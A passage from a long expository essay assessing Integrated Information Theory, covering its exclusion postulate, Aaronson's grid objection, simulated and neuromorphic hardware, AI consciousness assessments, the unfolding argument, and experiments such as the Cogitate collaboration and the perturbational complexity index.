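Aaronson also asked why a row of gates should be any different, since the points on a rope also have an order that we can see. IIT's proponents have since linked directed chains to the feeling of time passing. But a chain in which influence runs only forwards has a φs of zero, so it could contribute this feeling only as part of a larger complex.

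### How much should intuition count?

Tononi warned against relying on common sense, which once led people to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson replied that we learn what "conscious" means from clear cases, such as that people are conscious and rocks are not. He compared a theory that contradicts such cases to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice, which we would throw away.

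Adam McKenty, one of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that we can feel heat in many things, but each of us can observe consciousness directly only in ourselves. If we could feel heat only in an electric kettle, we might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Aaronson answered that the right comparison is with the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. But part of the dispute is whether those signs are reliable in systems very different from us.

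The intuition that a grid feels nothing is weaker evidence than a thermometer reading, but the case for overriding it is also weak because it depends on the postulates. Aaronson was less confident in any postulate than in the claim that a toaster is not conscious, and the exclusion postulate, at least, needs support that the axioms don't provide.

Tononi's strongest evidence came from the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules aren't connected to one another. Aaronson replied that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that nobody knows about. We dismiss this idea because it seems implausible, but Tononi rejects that kind of reasoning for the grid.

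Aaronson is right if the evidence is meant to show that the cerebellum is unconscious. But the exclusion postulate also supports a narrower prediction, that the complex responsible for a person's experience does not extend into the cerebellum. The patients' reports support this prediction whether or not the cerebellum has experiences of its own. Because the reports concern only one boundary in a brain, they provide very little evidence about grids.

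### High Φ and minimal experience

In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, Pautz (2015) asks what it would mean for the grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a human brain. According to IIT, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, but it isn't obvious what an experience of empty space would have more of.

Barrett and colleagues use this gap to defend the theory. They suggest describing consciousness with several quantities, including the average Φ over time, how much the contents of experience change, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid has an enormous Φ, but its contents never change and its structure is very simple. It would experience an empty expanse, with no sense of time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that its consciousness is minimal, however large the grid becomes.

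This makes the grid's supposed experience less extravagant, but it doesn't fully answer Aaronson. It depends on the grid being inactive, whereas Aaronson's circuits repeatedly process their own output. An exclusive-or grid with some gates on will generally keep changing, and so will the causes and effects its states specify.

Barrett and colleagues also say that an inactive grid would have one experience when first assembled and no more while it stayed inactive. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas, which use only the current state and the transition probabilities. If these stay the same, the grid should have the same Φ at every moment, so it seems more natural to say that its experience continues.

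Second, the appeal to simple structure works only for uniform networks. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from the 2023 version of the theory in which six units with varied connections and many feedback loops have a Φ of 11,452 ibits. Another six-unit network has only 0.48 ibits. Few people would expect six logic gates to have a rich experience, but Barrett and colleagues' reason for calling an experience minimal does not clearly apply to the first network, because it is not a uniform grid.

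Third, the reply addresses how much the grid experiences, but not whether it is a subject. Φ plays no part in selecting complexes, so a grid with the highest φs among overlapping sets still has its own boundary and experience. Barrett and colleagues accept that this may remain a problem, though a smaller one than unlimited consciousness.

Alexander Vlasov, another of Aaronson's readers, noticed how strange it is that, under the theory, a large grid could be highly conscious while a conventional computer simulating it would not be.

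### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) presents a small case of this kind. The simulated system, PQRS, has four logic gates with feedback between them. The computer that simulates it has 117 gates and is a stored-program computer, meaning it keeps its instructions in memory and can simulate a different system if given different instructions. The two systems produce the same sequence of outputs.

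Tononi and colleagues describe the complexes in each system, and Chandaria and colleagues give the values of Φ:

| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 4 | 117 |
| φs of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| Where φs is above zero | All four gates as one complex | Small parts, such as the clock and the memory registers |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | Less than 6 ibits |

The whole computer is not a complex, so the last figure can only describe its small parts. Tononi and colleagues add that these parts would have the same causal structures whatever the computer was simulating.

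A computer as a whole has zero integrated information if even one component is connected to the rest in only one direction, such as a clock that drives the other components but receives nothing from them.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, and that this doesn't depend on which function the computer simulates. They needed to demonstrate the second point because a program can affect the scores of a computer's parts even though it leaves the wiring unchanged. It changes the states stored in memory, which can act as background conditions for other parts, as Z did for A and B in the earlier example.

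From this small example, they argue that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly by simulating the brain's neurons, without having the person's experience. Part of this step is straightforward. Adding memory doesn't give the clock any inputs, so a larger computer with the same one-way component would still have a φs of zero as a whole.

Showing that a large computer contains no large complex is much harder. Even 117 gates give about 1.7 × 10³⁵ candidate complexes, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch therefore said only that they suspected a computer simulating a brain would break down into many tiny complexes, because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs.

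The example would also need updating if IIT adopts the 2025 revision of φs. PQRS is deterministic, so its own φs would fall to zero and it would no longer be a complex. A version with slightly unreliable gates might restore the contrast, but someone would have to recalculate the scores.

### Why programs are not candidates

IIT's candidates are sets of physical units, so a simulated neuron does not qualify, however detailed the simulation. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) likewise describes a simulation as virtual, with no causal structure of its own.

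A simulated star has no gravity, but the comparison works only if consciousness is like gravity, which is the point in dispute. Functionalists think consciousness is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. The variables in a program may also have causal power. Changing the stored value for simulated neuron A may change the value for neuron B a moment later, which looks like the kind of intervention IIT uses to identify causes.

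The rules for macro units in *Intrinsic units* provide a better argument. Macro units cannot share constituents or the background units that carry their effects over several time steps. In a conventional computer, the same circuits calculate the next state of one simulated gate after another. If the hardware behind each simulated gate were treated as one large unit, to give the computer four units with the same transition probabilities as P, Q, R and S, the four would have to share those circuits, so they can't all count as macro units.

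The exclusion of programs therefore depends heavily on this ban on sharing. A functionalist could reply that four processes taking turns on one circuit are still four processes.

### Feed-forward circuits

In a feed-forward circuit, a signal never returns to a unit it has already passed through. Every set of units in the circuit therefore has a φs of zero, as in the one-way chains described earlier. This means the circuit contains no complexes, no matter how large it is or what it can do.

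Yet a feed-forward circuit can match a circuit with feedback for any fixed number of steps. Take the pair A and B, which copy each other. To reproduce ten steps, we can build a line of eleven pairs. The first holds the starting state, and in each later pair, A copies the previous pair's B and B copies the previous pair's A. The last pair then shows what the original pair would show after ten steps. The original has a φs of 2, but no part of the 22-unit line has a φs above zero. (Critics use this kind of equivalence in the unfolding argument, which concerns whether anyone can test IIT.)

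### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists expect a faithful simulation of a conscious brain to be conscious. The PQRS example need not worry them, because according to Chandaria and colleagues, the computer produces the same outputs as PQRS with a different algorithm. Many functionalists think the algorithm matters as well as the output. A system that reproduces the workings of a brain neuron by neuron is a harder case for them.

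David Chalmers devised two arguments about such cases, and Cerullo argued in 2015 that IIT is vulnerable to both because it rejects computational functionalism. In the first, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final system is unconscious, the person's experience either vanished suddenly when one neuron was replaced or faded gradually while they sincerely went on describing bright colours and loud sounds. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible.

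In the second argument, surgeons leave part of the brain in place and install an artificial copy beside it, with a switch to change between the two. If the copy produces a different experience, or none, flipping the switch back and forth should change the person's experience each time. But the person would never notice, because everything they thought, remembered and said would stay the same. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also uses variations on neuron replacement to criticise IIT's rejection of functionalism.

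IIT's answer depends on the kind of replacement. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. If each device has the same connections as the neuron it replaces and counts as one unit, the transition probabilities and φs stay the same, so the person's experience survives and Chalmers's arguments cause no problem for IIT.

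A device that behaves like a neuron counts as one macro unit only if its parts form an integrated system. If the device contains a tiny conventional computer with a one-way clock, it does not qualify, because its parts together have a φs of zero. Two devices could therefore send the same signals at the same times but affect the person's consciousness differently because of what is inside them.

Suppose surgeons replace the neurons responsible for vision with devices that do not qualify. The complex would shrink to exclude that region, or break up. If it shrank, the remaining neurons would get the same signals as before, so the person would reason normally and say that they could see, without having any visual experience. Unlike the blind patients with brain damage who insist that they can see, this person would have no fault in how their brain processes information.

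IIT's proponents accept this consequence because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. They have little choice, since the theory allows something similar without any artificial parts. In the example of A, B and Z, switching Z's state back and forth makes the pair's φs alternate between 2 and 0 while A and B keep doing the same thing.

This problem is worse for IIT than for a theory that relies less on introspection. A computer simulating Tononi would write down the same axioms and call them self-evident. IIT's proponents can reply that their evidence is their experience, which the computer lacks, rather than the written report. But then whatever makes people write down the axioms would work the same way without experience, so people's agreement with the axioms is little support for them.

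### Conventional and neuromorphic chips

IIT doesn't require consciousness to be biological. Chandaria and colleagues call the theory functionalist in a broad sense, because it holds that two systems with the same causal structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. Unlike computational functionalism, it requires the hardware itself to have that structure.

A conventional processor keeps memory and calculation apart. It fetches data, performs an operation and stores the result, in time with a clock. Chandaria and colleagues say that this makes data flow sequentially through shared hardware, even when the algorithm has many mutual dependencies. Neuromorphic chips imitate some of the brain's physical organisation. They may have a separate physical component for each artificial neuron, keep memory and processing in the same place, and let each neuron send a signal whenever its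 input is strong enough, without a clock setting the timing.

IIT therefore predicts that the same neural network could produce a large complex on a neuromorphic chip and only tiny ones on a conventional processor, even if its outputs were the same on both. But even on a neuromorphic chip, a feed-forward network would score zero if its artificial neurons had no influence on their own next states. And if the chip used one circuit to update many artificial neurons in turn, those neurons could not count as separate units, for the same reason that the simulated gates in the 117-gate computer cannot.

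Chandaria and colleagues also consider whether a conventional machine could be integrated at a coarser grain. Its modules would have to read from and write to a shared state, so that a change to one module affected many others. This is possible in principle, but each module would have to meet the same conditions as any other macro unit, including being integrated internally.

### How assessments of AI consciousness use the theory

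Recent assessments of AI systems usually combine several theories instead of relying on one. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, include IIT as one of 13 perspectives. They asked experts which of a long list of indicators large language models from 2024 had, and calculated how the answers should affect the probability of consciousness under each perspective. They then averaged the results, weighting each perspective by how plausible other experts found it.

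The evidence counted against consciousness in these models but was not decisive. The overall likelihood ratio was 0.433, which would reduce a starting probability of one in six to about 8%. This ratio reflects all 13 perspectives, so it is not IIT's verdict. No one calculated φs, and Shiller and colleagues describe each perspective in terms of broad features, such as integration for IIT.

Chandaria and colleagues group theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as essential, and place IIT at the level of physical causal structure. Their illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Much of this range comes from how assessors weight the levels, since the same model can look promising as a computation but unpromising as a physical system.

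A 2026 study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that trained language models develop a core in their middle layers where information is spread across many parts and cannot be reduced to what each part contributes. This is a property of the numbers that the model calculates, although it resembles integrated information. Applying IIT would require determining whether the transistors that calculate those numbers form an integrated set, which the study does not address.

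The indicators that Chandaria and colleagues use for physical causal structure also differ from IIT's own requirements. They include a model of the world, a model of the self and competition for attention, though Chandaria and colleagues say none of these is strictly necessary. A grid of exclusive-or gates has none of the three, yet Tononi considers it a candidate for consciousness. An assessor who fully accepted IIT could therefore use these indicators and still reach a different verdict on a system than IIT implies.

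### A language model on many chips

A large language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. The calculation for each token runs forwards through the model's layers, and the token then becomes part of the input for the next token. The process as a whole therefore involves feedback, but under IIT this matters only if the hardware has suitable feedback.

If a company runs a model on a hundred conventional chips, the candidates under the exclusion postulate are sets of hardware units, not the model. The hundred chips together are a candidate, but their φs is zero if any component affects the rest without being affected in return. The chips could still contain a great many complexes. For instance, a common type of memory cell stores a bit in two inverters that keep each other in their current states. If the inverters count as units and never fail, the 2023 formulas give the pair a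 φs of 2, the same as for two units that copy each other. Any larger set that included either inverter would need a φs above 2 to be a complex.

These boundaries are unrelated to the ones users notice. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Chalmers has recently asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. It could be the model itself, the hardware running it, the thread of a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can continue across conversations. Chalmers prefers virtual instances in some cases and threads in others. IIT rules out all of these except the hardware, and probably rules out the hardware as a whole. Running a thousand conversations at once on the same chips doesn't create a thousand subjects, and moving a conversation to different chips doesn't move a subject with it.

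With a hundred neuromorphic chips, the number of complexes would depend on the connections between the chips. Each chip might be a separate complex, or all hundred might form one. As with the two hemispheres of a brain, strengthening the connections could turn many subjects into one, even if the model kept producing the same text.

Nobody has shown that conventional chips contain only tiny complexes, so the verdict on them remains uncertain. Computers use networks of exclusive-or gates to detect and correct errors, and some of these circuits could resemble Aaronson's counterexample. If one had enough feedback, it could have a higher Φ than any other complex in the machine, but its experience would be unrelated to the text produced by a language model running on the machine.

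## Whether the theory is scientific and what experiments have tested

Under IIT, a computer could fluently describe experiences it does not have, so nobody could check the theory by talking to the machine. Because of problems like this, some researchers conclude that IIT is not science. Their complaint applies especially to the exclusion postulate, because experiments have tested other parts of the theory much more directly.

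### The open letter and the replies

In June 2023, at a conference in New York, the Cogitate Consortium presented results from testing IIT against global workspace theory. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the consortium's paper for *Nature* and has his own theory of consciousness, posted a negative assessment online in August. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 researchers, that called IIT pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics objected that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of the theory, and that under IIT even plants might be slightly conscious.

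Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues restated the group's case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), arguing that IIT is unscientific because nobody could test its core claims even in principle. Their co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig, who had already published the best-known argument for this conclusion. By their criterion, a successful prediction gives IIT little support unless it depends on those core claims.

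Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the letter had "much fervor and little fact." In an earlier paper, *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021), several of IIT's proponents accept that behaviour and brain activity are essential tools for studying consciousness, but reject the assumption that science can account only for objective properties. By this standard, a theory also has to explain what experience is like, for example why a visual scene seems spread out in space.

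A theory could try to explain subjective experience and still make claims that nothing could refute. Ellia and colleagues can therefore answer the objection that IIT starts from introspection, but not the objection that it can't be tested.

Other researchers thought the letter treated IIT unfairly. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi, told Scientific American that critics could make the same complaint about other theories of consciousness (*Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*). A commentator in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) worried that policymakers would take the accusation as a judgment on the whole field. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assess the charge critically and look for constructive lessons in the dispute. They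 note that consciousness became an accepted scientific subject only about three decades ago.

Part of the disagreement comes from using the name IIT for two projects. Barrett, Seth and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the theory. The strong form identifies every experience, in any physical system, with the quantities that the theory defines. Researchers who adopt the weak form look only for measures of brain activity that help to explain conscious states in particular experiments. The weak form is clearly testable, but the exclusion postulate belongs to the strong form because it is supposed to hold for all matter.

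### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that IIT is either false or outside science. They direct the argument at every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. It has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
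3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Internal workings can't serve as a sign of consciousness from the start, because their connection with consciousness is what the experiments are supposed to discover.

Suppose two robots behave identically, but only one has feedback. Both say that they see a red square, and both stop saying so under conditions that make the square invisible to people. IIT implies that only the robot with feedback can have the experience it describes. If IIT's proponents believe the reports of the robot without feedback, they must reject their theory. If they dismiss those reports because the robot has no integrated information, they are assuming the theory in order to defend it.

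Doerig and colleagues argue that stimulating the brain directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the current from an electrode is just another input. They also make the argument in reverse, describing how to give a system as much integrated information as we like while it behaves like someone asleep.

IIT's proponents accept the second premise, at least for computations with a limited number of steps. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that could each open a tollbooth gate after counting eight coins. The circuits behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but they have different causal structures.

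The equivalence between networks with and without feedback can be exact even when their units are noisy. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a network of four noisy units that has feedback and a φs of 0.28 with a feed-forward chain whose φs is zero. Whatever input an experimenter sets, the output two steps later has the same probabilities in both, so the experimenter could not tell them apart with any number of such trials. They also prove that, for any chosen delay, every network with feedback has a feed-forward equivalent of this kind.

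### A twin of the same size

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) shows that some networks with feedback have feed-forward equivalents with exactly the same number of states. This removes a difference that a defender of IIT could otherwise appeal to. Unfolded networks usually need many more units than the originals, so the defender could suggest that integrated information matters because it lets a system do more with fewer parts.

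Their method works on the two units A and B that copy each other. We can build a twin from two other units, X and Y. X is on whenever A and B would differ, and Y matches A. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the two systems change as follows:

| A and B now | A and B next | X and Y now | X and Y next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
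| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each row describes the same step in two codes, but the wiring is different. X always keeps its state, while Y keeps its state if X is off and switches if X is on, so X affects Y but not the reverse.

This works because the four states fall into two halves, "A and B agree" and "A and B differ", and the states in each half always move together. Hanson and Walker's method requires a series of such divisions, each splitting the previous groups in half, until only single states are left. Networks that can't be divided this way still have feed-forward twins, but not ones with matching states.

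Hanson and Walker conclude that integrated information depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, and that a measure of consciousness should give the same result for both systems. IIT's proponents can reply that the labels stand for physical things. Flipping A changes what B does next, whereas flipping Y has no effect on X. X and Y also couldn't both count as coarser units of the original pair, because X would have to include both A and B, Y would include A, and units in IIT can't share constituents. So the systems differ physically, but this doesn't show that the difference matters to experience.

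In the 2014 version of IIT, which Hanson and Walker used, the twin is completely unconscious because single units cannot be complexes. In the 2023 version, the twin is two complexes, X and Y, each with a φs of 1 because its current state makes a difference to its own past and future. The original system is one complex with a φs of 2. The systems therefore differ in how many subjects they contain, and nobody could tell which number is right by observing the sequence of states, translated from one code to the other.

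### Are reports the only evidence?

One response is to reject the fourth premise and treat internal workings as evidence. These are easy enough to detect in a small network. In He and colleagues' example, recording one interior unit with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time gives 20 to 1 odds in favour of the network with feedback after about 17 trials. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that unfolding shows that two systems match at their boundaries, but not that they have the same mechanism.

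Doerig and colleagues could accept all of this. The recording shows which network has feedback, but we need a reason to link feedback to consciousness before we can say which one is conscious. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch suggest starting with people and other evolved organisms, whose behaviour is a good first guide to whether they are conscious. Researchers could find out what accompanies consciousness in human brains and then apply the result to systems whose behaviour is a poor guide. Astronomers similarly matched elements with spectral lines in the laboratory, then used the lines to work out what stars are made of.

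This method is reasonable, but human brains don't vary enough to support the conclusion IIT needs. Astronomers could test each element separately, whereas in people feedback comes together with living neurons and the functions a conscious brain performs. The same evidence would therefore also support a theory in which the functions matter and feedback is only how the brain carries them out.

Another response to the unfolding argument is that it would eliminate too many theories. A giant table listing the right output for every input could behave just like a brain with a global workspace. Workspace theorists could say that the table has a workspace too, because they define a workspace purely by its function. But *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that nobody has developed a principled method for deciding which input–output functions imply a workspace.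 If workspace theorists instead say that internal organisation matters, the argument applies to their theory as well. It is therefore unfair to single out IIT, though this doesn't make IIT any easier to test.

IIT's proponents can also appeal to their own experience, which gives each of them evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reports. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this appeal undermines the theory. If a system without experience would make the same reports, they argue, then experience has no causal power under IIT and we can't trust what people say about it, even though IIT's axioms rest on what people say about their experience.

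The first part of this reply goes too far. A singer and a recording can produce the same sound, but that doesn't mean the singer has no effect. Experience could cause our reports even if something else causes a robot's. The worry about trusting reports is more serious, because it arises whenever the reports would be the same with or without experience, as with the computer that simulates Tononi.

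### Magnetic pulses and the complexity index

The most useful experimental result IIT has inspired is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. Barrett and colleagues explain that the response of an unconscious brain stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at each electrode, while that of a conscious brain spreads further and varies more from place to place. The index measures this variety as a single number, which is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest.

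Researchers set the threshold between conscious and unconscious states by measuring people whose state they can establish by asking them (Boly, 2026, *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*). They can then apply it to patients who can't answer. In a 2016 study by Silvia Casarotto and colleagues, a threshold of 0.31 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states in 150 people who could report on their state at the time or afterwards. Of 38 brain-injured patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness, 36 scored above the threshold. So did 9 of 43 patients who showed no such signs, which suggests that some of them may have been conscious but unable to show it.

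These results support IIT's claim that consciousness requires a system to be both varied and integrated. Barrett and colleagues add that the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too. Even Cerullo's deliberately trivial theory about feedback loops can fit evidence of this general kind.

The perturbational complexity index doesn't test exclusion, because it doesn't compare overlapping sets of neurons. It should fall in dreamless sleep whether the main complex breaks up, as IIT implies, or the sleeper stays dimly conscious and later forgets the experience. Asking people after they wake can't distinguish these cases either, since they would say they experienced nothing in both.

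### The Cogitate experiment

Cogitate was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on the results that would count against each theory. Tononi, Koch and the neuroscientist Melanie Boly represented IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene global neuronal workspace theory, a version of global workspace theory that gives the front of the brain a central role. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

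The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. Of these participants, 120 had their brain activity measured by functional MRI and 102 by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The images were always clearly visible, so weak perception could not explain a failed prediction.

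Nobody calculated φs. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where and when the brain supports consciousness. IIT's proponents expect the main complex to lie mostly towards the back of the cortex, and made three predictions:

| Prediction | Main results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the back of the cortex reveals what people see, and adding frontal activity doesn't help | Electrodes at the back distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 70% at the front; adding the front gave no improvement | Passed |
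| Activity at the back lasts as long as the image does | 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked the image's duration; information about category lasted, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second | Passed the agreed criteria |
| Areas that respond to faces or objects stay synchronised with early visual areas | Synchrony lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred only at low frequencies | Failed |

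The second result was only a limited success for IIT, since just 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes showed the sustained activity it predicted, and the MEG data supported neither theory's account of timing. People could presumably see which way a face was turned for as long as it was on the screen, so the early loss of that information is difficult for IIT to explain.

Ferrante and colleagues consider the third result the most direct challenge to IIT, since the theory makes connections between neurons essential to consciousness. They acknowledge that the experiment may have missed some synchrony, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theory also had a serious failure. Its proponents expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared as well as when it appeared, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed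 this pattern in the main analysis.

Joel Snyder, one of the critics in the IIT-Concerned group, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. His objection applies better to the first two predictions than to the third. According to Ferrante and colleagues, several theories also locate visual experience at the back of the cortex, and some may share the prediction about timing, but the one about synchrony is more distinctive of IIT. IIT did worst on the synchrony prediction, which was the most specific test of the theory.

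Cogitate came closest to testing a boundary when it found that adding frontal activity did not improve decoding. We might expect this if the complex stops before the prefrontal cortex. But workspace theorists made the same prediction, because they think the front of the brain broadcasts information that is already present elsewhere. IIT's proponents did not treat the result as critical, since what an observer can decode from a region is different from the region's power over itself. And even if a person's experience comes from the back of the cortex, a larger set of neurons containing that region could have its own experience. The other two predictions concern a region's contents and connections, not whether sets overlapping it are conscious.

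*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, identifies the limits of the measurements as the main lesson of Cogitate. These limits included the lack of recordings from single neurons. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for experiments on monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from neurons more freely than in humans. Better recordings could help locate the neurons that support an animal's experience, but they would not by themselves show whether overlapping sets of neurons have experiences too.

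### What would test exclusion

The obvious prediction to test is that consciousness splits suddenly as the connection between the hemispheres weakens. Suppose doctors could gradually and reversibly cool the corpus callosum while a patient compared colours shown to the left and right of a central point. Each hemisphere sees only one of the colours, so the comparison depends on signals between the hemispheres.

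A smooth decline in performance would not count against IIT, because the theory doesn't predict a sudden change in the signals. A sudden collapse could have explanations other than the exclusion postulate, since networks can fail abruptly for ordinary reasons. The experiment would be informative only if researchers had another way to count conscious subjects.

The postulate combines two separate claims. The first is that the experience a person reports belongs to the set of neurons with the highest φs. The second is that no overlapping set has an experience of its own.

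Researchers could in principle test the first claim by calculating φs for many sets of neurons, finding the set with the highest value, and comparing that set with the effects of brain damage. If the set included most of the cerebellum, for instance, that would count against the claim. This would be a real test, even though a failure might mean that the formula for φs is wrong rather than exclusion.

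The calculation is far from feasible for a brain, and He and colleagues show that even very small networks are hard to measure. The highest possible φs for the four-unit network they consider is 1.21 bits, but if one unit goes unrecorded, the data may be compatible with values that differ by as much as 1.13 bits. A reliable 95% interval may then have to average at least 1.02 bits in width, however many trials the experimenter runs.

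With full access, it is easier to show that φs exceeds a threshold than to estimate its exact value. For one four-unit network, He and colleagues needed a median of about 39,000 observed transitions to establish that φs was above 1.004 bits. They also found that halving the distance to a point where φs jumps requires about four times as many trials. We should expect something similar when two candidates have nearly equal scores, because a smaller gap takes more data to detect. An experiment on the hemispheres would therefore be hardest at the point where IIT predicts the split.

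The second claim faces a different problem, which better measurements would not solve. If a larger set of neurons had its own experience, that set could not report the experience separately, because the person's words come from the same neurons whether one subject is present or many.

The difficulty is especially clear with Blackmon's duplicates, the embedded brain region S and its detached copy S*, because they have the same internal workings, unlike the robots in the unfolding argument. Every recording from inside S and S* would match, and so would their responses to any manipulation confined to their own units. An experimenter could detect that S is attached to the rest of a brain, but that would test the exclusion postulate only if we already knew that the attachment affected whether S was conscious. So even researchers who accept internal workings as evidence have no obvious way to confirm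 that S lacks experience.

### Metaphysics or pseudoscience

Mørch agrees that IIT is not a purely scientific theory, but rejects the charge of pseudoscience. In the abstract of a University of Oslo talk, *The Integrated Information Theory (IIT)*, Mørch argues that its untestable parts are philosophy or metaphysics, and that any theory of consciousness needs such parts because of its subject matter. The exclusion postulate is Mørch's main example. Other theories also have to take a position on whether conscious systems can overlap, and their proponents seem to have no firmer basis for their answers.

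This view overlaps with the critics' position. Klincewicz and colleagues also think that IIT has core claims that experiments can't test, and the disagreement is partly about what to call such a theory. "Pseudoscience" suggests something that falsely presents itself as science. The term would fairly describe citing the complexity index or Cogitate as evidence that overlapping systems are unconscious, but it poorly describes a postulate that its proponents openly defend with philosophical arguments, even if those arguments are weak.

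Mørch's comparison with other theories seems right when the question is how many subjects a brain contains, because workspace theory has no experiment that answers it either. A workspace theorist can still study when people become aware of a face without deciding whether the workspace minus one neuron is also conscious, and a doctor can use the complexity index without counting subjects.

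## Whether a maximization rule could fix the boundaries of agents

An agent boundary separates what acts from what it acts on. When a gardener prunes a hedge, the boundary lies between the gardener and the hedge. It is hard to explain or judge an action without knowing what performed it, whereas a doctor can treat a patient without settling how many subjects the patient's brain contains. Some researchers use IIT to look for agents as well as conscious wholes. For example, *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) proposes using the theory to measure agency in living things.

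The boundary of a complex need not match the boundary of an agent. A complex needs power only over itself, while an agent has to affect something outside itself. Two units that copy each other have a φs of 2 even if nothing else ever responds to them, so they could be a conscious whole without being an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. Goals play no part in the calculation of φs.

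### A controller, a notebook, a cell and a firm

Suppose a camera feeds a layered network that steers a car, and no signal inside this controller returns to a unit it has passed through. We would naturally draw the agent boundary around the controller, or perhaps the whole car, but the exclusion postulate gives no boundary there because no set of units in a feed-forward circuit has a φs above zero. The only loop runs through the world, since steering moves the car and this changes what the camera records. If the car's position also counts as a unit, any candidate that contains the controller and has a positive φs must include part of what the controller acts on.

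A different problem is that where we draw an agent's boundary can depend on what we want to know. Consider a person with a poor memory who keeps addresses in a notebook. Counting the notebook as part of the agent helps us predict whether the person will find the museum, but it doesn't help us find out who wrote down the wrong address. Abel and colleagues cite a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which we can treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as a separate object, depending on what the person is doing.

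The exclusion postulate gives the same answer for both purposes. The notebook exchanges only a few words at a time with its owner's brain, so including it would probably lower φs, and it lies outside the complex. The hand that writes in it presumably lies outside too, so the rule can't separate the person from the notebook without also separating them from their hand.

When a white blood cell chases a bacterium, both the cell and the body fighting the infection act on the bacterium. *A Matter of Time* (2026) presents a theory of biological agency that covers both single cells and multicellular organisms. It defines agency as a system's own anticipatory control over how it interacts with its environment, and requires researchers to state the scale at which they are looking for it. This definition allows a cell and the body around it to both be agents, whereas the exclusion postulate doesn't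 allow both to be complexes, and the body probably isn't one.

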